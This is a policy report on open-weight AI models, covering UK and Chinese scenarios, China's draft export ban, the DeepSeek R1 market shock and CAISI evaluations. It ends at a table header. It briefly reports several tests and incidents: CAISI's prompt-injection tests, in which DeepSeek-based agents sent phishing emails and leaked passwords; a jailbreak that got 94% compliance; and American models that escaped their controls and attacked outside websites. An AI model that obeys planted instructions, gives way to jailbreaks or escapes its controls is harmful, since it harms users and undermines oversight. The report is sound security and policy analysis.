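The release in this scenario is part of the story rather than a decision by a company or government for commercial or political reasons, so officials who use the scenario have no publisher to bargain with. Closed developers also have to catch up with open ones, the reverse of the usual lag. Real open-weight models near the frontier have come from companies, and the largest need expensive hardware. GO-Science concludes that rules might have to cover anyone who adapts a model. It also concludes that governments should consider ways to track,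 control or shut down models after release, though this would be very difficult once the weights are public.

GO-Science wrote a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), with AISI and the UK's science ministry. The access axis now runs from a world where a few companies and countries monopolise the frontier and closed models far outperform open ones, to a world where many compete and open models are about as capable as closed ones. Only one scenario, Open Frontier, scores 5.

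In Open Frontier, conflict limits the supply of computing power, and AI progress slows after 2028. The best closed models remain useful for research, but most businesses can do without them and choose cheaper open-weight ones. The value of the leading AI companies falls, which sets off a wider market correction. By 2030, Chinese models are the default outside the United States and Europe, and Western rules have little influence over them. Criminals and states can automate cyberattack campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.

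| Scenario | Set | Capability | Access | Safety or security | Use or adoption | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 2025 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2025 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Open Frontier | 2026 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Slow Burn | 2026 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The capability scores in the two sets are not comparable. In the 2026 set, even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than today's. Open Frontier and Slow Burn, both in that set, have the same capability score but different access scores, which is the closest either set comes to a controlled comparison. Defenders generally keep pace with attackers in Slow Burn, and GO-Science attributes the difference from Open Frontier partly to the loss of monitoring and safeguards.

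The two stories differ in more than openness. In Open Frontier, businesses also give AI more autonomy and countries cooperate less. The access axis combines openness with price and with the number of companies and countries at the frontier, so a world of many cheap closed models could also score well on it. The writers chose the outcomes, so the comparison can show how experts expect openness to matter, but not whether they are right.

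The new set pairs openness with slow progress because, as GO-Science notes, a six-month lag matters less when AI improves slowly. Kokotajlo makes the corresponding argument that a lag matters more when progress is fast. In Transformation Economy, where progress continues at its recent pace, open-weight models are about 18 months behind, twice the longest estimate made in 2026.

Because of this pairing, the Department of Health and Social Care did not test its plans against Open Frontier, the one scenario in which open-weight models have nearly caught up. The department wanted to test its plans against advanced AI, so it assumed high capability and picked the three scenarios that have it. This excluded Open Frontier, even though that scenario includes frequent attacks on critical infrastructure. A scenario with both high capability and high access, as in the 2025 set, would have avoided the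 problem.

Canada's exercise is less useful on open weights. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, varies how capable AI becomes, whether people can control it, and how many actors are at the frontier. It lists open weights, along with stolen weights and distillation, among six reasons why there might be more actors at the frontier. None of the five scenarios selected is defined by an open release.

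### A Chinese model as capable as Mythos

The Open Frontier scenario depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. GO-Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that officials can test their own ideas, but in this one a decision in Beijing could matter more than anything the UK government does. ChinaTalk staff writers Irene Zhang, Aqib Zakaria and Lily Ottinger wrote about that decision in July 2026.

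ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* imagines that Z.AI builds GLM 6, a model equal to Claude Mythos. Anthropic gives only selected organisations access to Mythos, under Project Glasswing, to find and repair software flaws. The writers say the real equivalent could come from any Chinese laboratory. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, had said China would have one before the end of 2026. The writers consider three responses plausible and do not say which is most likely.

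In the first branch, Z.AI announces GLM 6 on social media and publishes the weights a few hours later. Within days, security researchers find that it can discover unknown flaws as well as Mythos, and foreign companies find that it is cheap and good enough to replace American models. Officials in Beijing are torn. They had believed that China was better at cyberattacks than anyone except the US National Security Agency, and now anyone with enough hardware can compete. American companies and their partners have also had time to repair their systems with Mythos, so attacks may hurt Chinese companies more. Beijing lets the release stand but quietly starts testing every later model for cyber capabilities before allowing publication.

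The second branch is a Chinese version of Glasswing. In August, a senior leader hints that important models should go to ministries and large companies first. Z.AI then postpones the launch of GLM 6 and discovers how dangerous the model is. It proposes Project IceFeather to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Ministries and state companies such as State Grid, which runs much of the electricity network, use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. The Ministry of State Security looks for flaws to exploit abroad.

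The evaluation then drags on because officials would share the blame if a released model did harm, and none of them wants to approve it. The growing American lead eventually forces a decision. Z.AI sells access to GLM 6 through its own service and publishes only a much weaker version. Provincial governments and companies such as Huawei get access two months after the first group. Other Chinese firms wait several months more, by which time rival laboratories have similar models.

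In the third branch, GLM 6 never leaves the laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours of it. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a later podcast, calls this "full nationalization". It also mentions that Chinese AI models predicted this outcome, though that is weak evidence. The table's entries under secrecy are inferences from the other two branches.

| | Open release | Staged access | Secrecy |
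|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Wants the world to adopt Chinese technology and accepts some attacks at home | Wants to repair its own systems first and find flaws abroad | Would want a capability that rivals cannot study or copy |
| Washington | Complains about distillation, bars contractors from using Chinese open models, and urges American laboratories to publish | Presses OpenAI to publish an equivalent with weakened cyber functions | Would have to guess how capable the model is |
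| Z.AI | Follows its usual practice, then waits anxiously for the consequences | Wants to stay on good terms with the state and keep its best model to sell | Would depend on the state for income |
| Investors | Value the company at almost $500 billion | Worry that it may sell only to state customers | Would have little to invest in |

The first two branches make opposite assumptions about how publishing the weights affects a developer's business. In the first, giving away GLM 6 makes Z.AI one of China's largest companies. In the second, its leaders refuse to publish the full model because they would lose their main source of income. Both assumptions could be true for different companies, but the first needs more explanation. Anyone can sell access to a published model, so Z.AI would have to persuade customers to buy from it rather than from a cheaper host.

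Both branches also end with the state checking models for cyber capabilities before release. The lasting difference is that in the first branch, a model as capable as Mythos is already online. In a wargame, that branch therefore represents a government that acts one model too late.

Other China specialists leaned towards a variant of the second branch. On a ChinaTalk podcast, Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment discussed why the Chinese version of Glasswing would come from the state rather than a laboratory. Chinese regulators already test what models say about politics, but it was unclear whether that system could also deal with hacking.

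### Support for openness, with conditions

When the scenarios appeared, Beijing was both encouraging open models and attaching conditions to them. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes the organisation as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad and says that Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions. But the planning ministry linked the sharing of open models to compliance systems, and the standards body began drafting rules for how developers release and reuse them.

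According to ChinaTalk, Xi praised openness in a July speech at the World AI Conference but also called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and measures to prevent misuse.

The new organisation fits the motive ChinaTalk gives Beijing in the open-release branch, which is to make other countries rely on Chinese technology. Many already do. Rakuten AI 3.0, a government-funded model that was Japan's largest when it appeared in March 2026, turned out to be an adaptation of DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is adapted from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

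But Homeland Security Newswire points out that an institution that can distribute a resource can also ration it. Beijing could offer its best models to member governments first and to everyone else later or never. None of the three branches covers this. The staged access in the second branch starts with Chinese ministries and moves outwards through Chinese companies, so a designer who wanted to include friendly foreign governments would have to add a stage.

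Regulators were also considering restrictions. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report of 7 July that they might limit overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reported talks on export controls between the Commerce Ministry and the developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). It described Beijing as trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks and the state's ability to control the models.

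### The draft export ban

In October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced plans to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that language models officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on overseas deployment. The proposal was still a draft when they wrote about it in November.

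The three branches in ChinaTalk's scenario are publishing a model, giving it to trusted users and hiding it. The ministry's proposed ban matches none of them. It distinguishes between users in China and users abroad, but a company cannot publish a file for Chinese users alone. If the ban covers weights, it therefore amounts to a ban on publishing them, in China as well as abroad. The American export order to Anthropic in June faced the same difficulty.

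A ban would also deprive Beijing of a benefit of open weights. Homeland Security Newswire notes that open weights let Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence while the United States was restricting Chinese companies' access to technology. Officials must have thought the risk serious, or the capability valuable, to consider giving this up.

How a player should represent Beijing depends on which of the two it was. In ChinaTalk's first branch, officials worry about attacks on poorly protected Chinese companies. An export ban would only partly address that worry, because an attacker inside China could still use the model legally. Charles Li, an analyst at the cybersecurity firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets. His explanation fits the clause about "world-leading" models better, since a model can be world-leading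 without being especially good at hacking. It is also closer to the likely motive for secrecy, although the ministry's proposal is about exports and would not hide a model from Chinese users.

### What the developers released

Chinese developers did not all respond in the same way. Z.AI, the real company behind the fictional GLM 6, was the first to respond. It carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, which resembles a much shorter version of the staged-access branch, with no reported role for the state. It then published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, as in the first branch.

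With Commey's illustrative rates, the two weeks Z.AI planned would give selected defenders a 9% chance of being ready in time. ChinaTalk's staged access lasts two months and then "another few months". If that totals five months, the same formula gives defenders a chance of about 55%. The published model could still do harm after the review, as its Firefox exploits showed.

Ding and Anderson report that Tencent chose to reduce the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The nearest equivalent in the scenarios is in the second branch, where Z.AI publishes a weaker version of GLM 6 while the full model goes to ministries and paying customers. Ding and Anderson mention no stronger version of Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

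Tencent and Moonshot may have had a motive that ChinaTalk's writers did not give to Z.AI, which was to keep their foreign customers. If the Commerce Ministry bans tools that can attack infrastructure, a developer can stay in the export market by reducing its model's cyber functions until it cannot carry out such attacks. In an exercise, a player running a Chinese company should have this option, because it may satisfy regulators without keeping the whole model closed.

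Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, thinks it is worthwhile to remove material on cyberattacks from the training data, but says that no method eliminates the risk. Bengio and colleagues found that defences added after training would be even weaker.

Weaker models may also be less useful to defenders. According to Ding and Anderson, the new models combine reduced offensive abilities with better defensive ones, but the two are hard to separate, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, might have got less help in July from a GLM model that knew less about attacks.

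Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights, so users could not download and customise the full model. This resembles the end of the second branch, where Z.AI sells access and keeps its best model to itself. But nobody has reported that ministries got the new Qwen first, and Alibaba may have wanted to earn more from it. None of ChinaTalk's three branches includes a company that sells the public access to a closed model for ordinary commercial reasons, as most leading American companies already do.

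### Why the restrictions came early

Beijing and the developers started to act before anyone had established that a Chinese model equalled Mythos. In November, Li, the TeamT5 analyst, said only that Chinese models were reportedly narrowing the gap. In ChinaTalk's first branch, the state tightens its rules because GLM 6 has already spread around the world. The real Commerce Ministry proposed its ban without waiting for such a shock. In that respect it acted more like the officials in the second branch, who respond to the American Mythos before Z.AI knows what GLM 6 can do.

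Smaller shocks may have been enough. Ding and Anderson mention that American models had escaped their controls and attacked outside websites during the summer. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities would reach the point where they could do real harm, and that their biological abilities would soon follow. Officials and developers could have drawn their conclusions from these events, or from Washington's response to Mythos.

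How far the state caused the companies' decisions is less clear. The journalists describe the decisions as following a series of government signals, but they do not report an order to any company. The October draft cannot explain Z.AI's review in August, though the talks reported in July might. Tencent released Hy4 within weeks of the draft, so if it filtered the training data, it had probably started well before the ministry announced anything. The companies may have guessed what officials wanted, acted on private advice, or worried about their own liability. ChinaTalk's scenarios allow for such guesswork, since in them Z.AI proposes Project IceFeather after a single speech.

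The secrecy branch is difficult to test, because if a ministry had a Chinese equivalent of Mythos and kept quiet about it, the public record would look much as it does now. The events of 2026 show that Chinese developers did not keep everything secret, but one of them could still be hiding something.

Parts of the other two branches happened at the same time between August and November. One developer published its weights after a review, two weakened their models and another withheld its weights, while the Commerce Ministry worked on a rule that could affect them all. In the scenarios, Beijing settles on one policy for one company's model. A game with a single Chinese team would probably miss this mix of responses. Separate players for the Commerce Ministry, the internet regulator and two or three developers could reproduce it, because each would have its own reasons for or against publishing.

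Exercises about open weights usually cover what happens when a dangerous model appears online. Alibaba's decision raises the question of what happens to people who rely on free Chinese models when the next one isn't released. They keep the weights they have, but their models fall further behind each month. Sea-Lion's developers, for example, could stay with an old version of Qwen, pay for a closed model or look for another supplier. GO-Science recommends testing plans against trends that people expect to continue but that might stop, and the supply of Chinese open-weight models is now one of them. A government could start with Open Frontier, announce halfway through that Beijing has banned further releases, and ask its officials what they would do about the systems they had already built.

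## DeepSeek R1 and the market shock of January 2025

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek published R1, Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company ever had. Nvidia is the main supplier of AI processors, and its fall was a small version of the market correction in GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario.

### A week between release and reaction

DeepSeek published R1's weights on Monday 20 January 2025, under a licence that let anyone copy and reuse them. US markets were closed that day for a public holiday and reopened on Tuesday. But in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy finds that share prices moved mainly between Friday 24 and Monday 27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses of the model had circulated.

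*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) reports that US Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the day of the release and kept rising until 28 January. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of mainstream attention to 27 January. The app may explain the timing of the market shock better than the weights do, since investors are more likely to notice a popular app than model weights on Hugging Face.

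On that Monday, Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86%, a loss of $589 billion in market value, as *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reported. Fortune (2025) reported that the chip designer Broadcom fell over 19% and the manufacturer TSMC over 15%, though these figures may reflect the day's lows rather than closing prices. KrASIA's *DeepSeek's open-source AI roils markets, sending tech stocks into a tailspin* reports that the main semiconductor index had its steepest one-day drop since March 2020. The investment firm T. Rowe Price noted that the selling spread to energy, utility and industrial companies linked to data centres.

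The market as a whole fell much less, and several large technology companies gained. Taboga compares closing prices on the Friday and the Monday.

| Company or index | Change, 24 to 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |

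Companies were also publishing their quarterly results that week, so Taboga does not claim that R1 caused all of these changes.

Chip and AI shares rallied on Tuesday, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, describes the sell-off as sharp but short-lived in its *Stress testing* for the end of 2025. It dates the start of another sell-off, over US tariffs, to 18 February, so share prices that spring are a poor guide to how long the effect of R1 lasted. Nvidia's quarterly revenue is a better guide, and it rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

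### What investors inferred, and why others disagreed

R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then the leading closed reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also reported spending $5.576 million on computing to train R1's base model. Stanford University's AI Index had estimated training costs of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

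If other developers could do the same, they would need far fewer processors to reach a given level of capability. Analysts had based their forecasts of chip sales on much higher spending, so investors lowered their valuations of the companies that make chips, build data centres and supply them with electricity.

Open weights made part of this argument easier to believe, because any hosting company could run R1 and find out what that cost. With a closed model, a low price might be a temporary subsidy. Taboga points out that the cost of renting processors limited what anyone could charge for R1. However, the weights don't show what DeepSeek spent on training.

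The training figure was the weaker part of the case. DeepSeek had reported it itself, and it excluded earlier research and trial experiments. DeepSeek had also already published it with the base model, V3, in December 2024, and no comparable sell-off had followed. A later paper put the cost of the final reinforcement-learning stage of R1's training at about $294,000, but investors did not have that number in January.

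On 29 January, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek's costs left out some of the work that went into R1, because OpenAI had paid for it. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that nobody had confirmed the claim. OpenAI also responded by cutting its prices twice within days and, on 31 January, releasing a new reasoning model, o3-mini.

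The biggest dispute was over whether cheaper AI would reduce total demand for computing. If each task needs a tenth as much computing, total demand falls only if people run fewer than ten times as many tasks. T. Rowe Price argued that cheaper AI could bring adoption forward. Nvidia praised R1 as an example of "Test Time Scaling", which means using more computing while a model works out its answer. Nvidia sells the hardware for this, so it had a commercial interest in emphasising it.

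Later events supported Nvidia's side of the argument. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs requests to many different models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23%, but weekly use of those models still grew almost 40-fold. OpenRouter is only one marketplace and may have grown faster than the industry. Still, its figures and Nvidia's revenue fit the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it.

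Investors who expected sales of AI processors to shrink were therefore wrong, at least over the next 18 months. Some may instead have expected sales to grow less than they would have without R1, and nobody can check that against what happened.

### Which firms gained and which lost

An event study measures how far share prices depart from what the rest of the market would lead one to expect. Zhao, then a doctoral student at Singapore Management University, applied the method to R1 in a preliminary draft. The abnormal return of firm i on day t is

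AR_i,t = R_i,t − E(R_i,t)

R is the actual return, and E(R) is the expected return from a standard model with three factors: the movement of the whole market, the difference in returns between small and large companies, and the difference in returns between cheap and expensive shares. Zhao added up the abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January.

To find the firms most likely to use a free model, Zhao counted words related to generative AI in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls and divided the firms at the median. The comparison excluded AI developers and their hardware suppliers. Firms above the median did 1.2% better than those below it, which amounts to about $200 billion for the 733 firms in the higher group. That is about a third of Nvidia's loss, though Zhao calls the two comparable.

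The gain is relative, so these firms' shares did not necessarily rise. It was larger among firms short of money and among those with secrets to protect, such as companies that spend heavily on research. Both would have reasons to want a model they can run themselves without paying for each request or sending data to a supplier. AI developers and hardware suppliers, which Zhao examined separately, had abnormal returns of −4.6%.

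Donald Trump's inauguration also took place on 20 January, and companies were discussing tariffs. To test whether these could explain the result, Zhao divided firms by how often they mentioned tariffs and found no significant difference. The first group did not do better in the days before the release, but continued to do better for up to a month afterwards, which makes a brief burst of enthusiasm less likely as an explanation.

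Zhao found a stronger effect among Chinese companies, whose staff had no official access to ChatGPT. Zhao also used two investor websites to ask listed Chinese companies about their plans. Of the 925 that replied, 23.2% said they had already deployed DeepSeek and 31.6% said they planned to.

Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025, but Meta's did not. Exercise designers often miss such differences because they model the economic effect of a release only as a fall in technology shares. Zhao's results suggest that a finance minister in such a game should also hear from companies that want to keep the free model.

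### Measures against the app and the weights

Most early official measures concerned DeepSeek's own service. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. On 4 February, Australia banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from federal government devices, and Taiwan and the state of Texas restricted official use around the same time. In mid-February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea while the privacy regulator looked into it, and downloads resumed in April.

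In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley went further, introducing a bill on 29 January to ban imports of AI technology developed in China.

| Measure | App and online service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | Covered | Not covered, if the user sends DeepSeek no data |
| South Korea's suspension | New downloads of the app covered, website still available | Not covered |
| Australia's ban | Covered on government devices | Perhaps covered on the same devices |
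| Hawley's bill | Would probably have covered them | Would probably have covered new downloads |

The regulators in Italy and South Korea were worried about users' personal data. That worry largely disappears when a company runs the weights on its own machines. Zhao notes that firms could also use R1 through American cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure, at around a thirtieth of the running cost of o1. A government could therefore block the Chinese app while its own companies kept using the model.

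None of these measures dealt with a criminal who had a private copy of R1. Hawley's bill came closest, but it was only a proposal and would not have affected copies outside the United States. RAND Europe's FlowGPT exercises concentrated on this kind of misuse, whereas the first officials to act on R1 treated it mainly as a privacy and security problem on their own devices.

### What the US government tested

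In September 2025, eight months after the sell-off, the US government's standards institute, NIST, published a detailed assessment by its AI centre, CAISI. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, of which it solved over 20% more.

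CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. This suggests that DeepSeek's price advantage was short-lived. It does not mean that investors had misread the prices in January, because American developers had released cheaper models since then.

CAISI tested the security of AI agents by planting malicious instructions to divert them from their task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those built on the leading American models, and some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords in the simulation. Running its own copy of the model does not protect a company from this weakness, so banning the app would not fix it.

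CAISI also found that the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The difference matters for an app or a hosted service, but less for someone who has the weights and can remove the safeguards. One of the American models evaluated, gpt-oss, also has open weights.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. The Trump administration had instructed CAISI in its AI plan to study Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, despite the warnings that winter.

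By the time DeepSeek's V4 Pro appeared in April 2026, CAISI could respond within weeks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May, puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose had made V4 Pro look level with models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that were not public.

To combine the results, CAISI used a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is

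p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. On the scale that CAISI publishes, 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

V4 Pro did better on cost than its predecessors. CAISI found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

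### Releases that caused less alarm

There was no sell-off like January's when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Taboga treats gpt-oss as part of the American response to open competition, since a company can give away one model and still earn money from the products around it. AllMind AI's *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares slide after DeepSeek unveils new open-source model* reports that shares in two Chinese rivals did fall after DeepSeek previewed V4, Zhipu by 8% and MiniMax by 4.7%, but it is an automated news summary and so rather weak evidence.

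| | R1 | gpt-oss | V4 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chinese, unfamiliar to most investors | American, known for closed models | Chinese, by now famous |
| Capability | Close to the best closed reasoning model | Below OpenAI's best closed models | About eight months behind, by CAISI's estimate |
| Cost | About 1/27 of the price of o1-preview | Some versions run on consumer hardware | Often cheaper than an American model of similar ability |
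| Shares that fell | Chipmakers and data-centre companies | No comparable sell-off | Two Chinese developers |

R1 was unusual in being near the frontier, available at a small fraction of the usual price, and made by a company that few investors had been watching. Its Chinese origin cannot fully explain the market shock, because V4 came from the same Chinese company. A low price was not enough either, since gpt-oss was also cheap to run. Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in July 2026, but at a much higher price than R1's, and Nvidia's shares fell by only 4.6%.

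Surprise was probably the most important of these. By August 2025 investors knew that good open-weight models could be cheap, and they had also seen demand for processors hold up. Another cheap, good model gave them little reason to sell. But surprising news also has to be noticed. DeepSeek made much the same claim about training costs when it released V3 in December 2024, and it went almost unnoticed. R1 got attention through a free app that millions of people could try.

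Nobody can confidently separate these causes, because there are so few cases and the news was different in each period. An exercise could reasonably make the market's response depend on what investors learn from the release about costs, and give them several days to work it out.

### How stress tests model a fall in AI shares

Central banks and investment funds also write scenarios about AI, including stress tests, which assume a damaging event and calculate the losses. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already had a stress test for AI when R1 appeared. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* for the end of 2024 supposes that AI investments fail to make profits because of regulation, technological setbacks or scarce supplies. In this scenario, the fund's shareholdings lose 29% of their value over up to five years. AsianInvestor's *World's largest SWF maintains tech stance despite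 DeepSeek AI shock* reports that the fund kept its technology holdings after the sell-off.

A year later the fund made the scenario much harsher, because AI spending had grown and a few companies made up more of the market. In the new version, the shares it holds lose 53%, while its bonds gain 10% because central banks are assumed to cut interest rates. The fund loses 35% overall, or about 7.4 trillion kroner.

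The International Monetary Fund's scenarios are about economic output. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) summarises the fund's October 2025 scenario, in which AI shares fall moderately and borrowing conditions tighten. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports a more severe version from a year later. The news service MoneyAM reports a July 2026 Bank of England estimate for Britain.

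| Scenario | Trigger | Assumed size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund, end of 2024 | Regulation, technological setbacks or scarce supplies | Shares −29%, whole fund −18% | Up to five years |
| Norway's fund, end of 2025 | AI spending fails to raise productivity | Shares −53%, whole fund −35% | Short to medium term |
| IMF, October 2025 | AI firms' earnings disappoint | Global growth 0.4% below the baseline | Not specified in the IMF's summary |
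| IMF, October 2026 | Disappointing productivity or profits cut AI investment | World GDP −1.1%, US output −1.8% | By 2028 |
| Bank of England, July 2026 | A fall in AI shares, with no cause reported | UK GDP lower by up to 2.2 percentage points | Not reported |

None of these five scenarios specifies the release of an open-weight model as its trigger. The Norwegian fund mentions the sell-off of early 2025 as a hint of what it had modelled, but the trigger in its next scenario is AI falling short of expectations.

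The R1 sell-off had the opposite cause. Investors sold Nvidia because AI seemed to be getting cheaper faster than they had expected, which is good news for productivity. The closest trigger in the table is the IMF's, in which profits disappoint. This might happen to a company whose model works well if customers can get something nearly as good for far less.

The difference affects how a modeller should distribute losses among companies. The Norwegian fund translates each scenario into changes in a few quantities, including expected dividends and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares. If AI fails to raise productivity, expected dividends fall at the companies that sell AI and at many that hoped to use it. After an open-weight release, expected dividends might fall at the sellers but rise at the users.

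Suppose that AI suppliers make up 10% of a portfolio and lose 17%, as Nvidia did, while likely users of AI make up 30% and gain 1.2%, Zhao's figure. If the other shares don't move, the suppliers take 1.7% off the portfolio and the users add 0.36%, for a net loss of about 1.3%. The weights are invented, but the example shows how a record fall at one company can leave a diversified investor with a small loss. It also shows how much milder the R1 shock was than a stress scenario in which shares lose half their value.

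A similar surprise could do more damage now. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) quotes the IMF's view that AI-linked assets make up a large part of the share and credit markets. Shareholders can wait for prices to recover, but companies that borrowed to build data centres have to keep paying interest. If an open-weight release made lenders doubt that AI companies could repay their debts, the shock could last much longer than the one in January 2025.

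Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the Bank planned to war-game a shock in which AI destroys large numbers of jobs and businesses, and to consider adding the results to its stress tests of banks. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was also running simulations focused on herding, in which many traders act alike at once. This could matter for an open-weight release, because if AI agents assessed each new model as soon as it appeared and traded on the result, the market might react in less than the week it took after R1's release.

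The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* for October 2026 lists three main risks: an AI-driven market correction, severe cyber incidents and a sharp rise in government bond yields. An open-weight model that was cheap and good at hacking could contribute to the first two at the same time. Lenders would be questioning AI companies' profits while banks and exchanges were dealing with attacks. A supervisor could rehearse that combination, which none of the five scenarios in the table includes.

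## Kimi K3 and the reactions of 2026

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own app and online service, and published the weights 11 days later. Governments therefore knew that anyone would soon be able to download a 2.8-trillion-parameter model close to the frontier. British and American testers used the time to examine it. Investors sold AI shares well before the weights were public, and a group of companies urged the US government not to restrict open models.

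| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 and promises the weights by 27 July |
| 17 July | AI and chip shares fall in Asia, then in the United States |
| 23 July | AISI and CAISI publish a preliminary assessment |
| 24 July | 25 companies and groups publish an open letter defending open weights |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights |
| 12 August | AISI and CAISI update their assessment |

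### Eleven days' notice

The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes the delay to work with hosting partners and open-source maintainers to make K3 run reliably elsewhere. The company did not describe the delay as a security review, so the warning governments received was largely a by-product of engineering work.

Hugging Face's page *Kimi-K3* (2026) publicly counted down to the release and offered an email "the moment the weights are public". With less than two days to go, 230 people were waiting. Attackers could have signed up for the email as easily as defenders.

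Moonshot's claims were more modest than some of the news coverage. It wrote that K3 still trailed two American closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance. It said K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one engineering task, speeding up the small programs that run calculations on AI processors. IBTimes Australia's *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets* presented almost exactly this result as Moonshot's description of the model's overall performance. Investors who relied on such reports would have thought K3 was stronger than Moonshot claimed.

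Some of the scores Moonshot reported also reflect the American models' safeguards. On one of the company's in-house coding tests, 10% of the tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber protections, which may have lowered its score. A score affected this way is a fair measure of what a paying customer gets, but it can make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is.

### A sell-off with several causes

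R1 had been online for a week before share prices moved much, but they moved within a day of K3's announcement, ten days before anyone could download the model. Investors in K3's case were therefore reacting to the announcement of a capable and fairly cheap Chinese model, and at most to the promise that its weights would be released.

The American closing prices come from CNA's *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades* and VietTimes' *Mô hình AI của Trung Quốc gây chấn động*. The Asian figures come mainly from Vedomosti's *Китайская модель Kimi K3 обрушила акции мировых ИИ-компаний* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports the rise in shares of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

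| Company or index | Change | When | Source |
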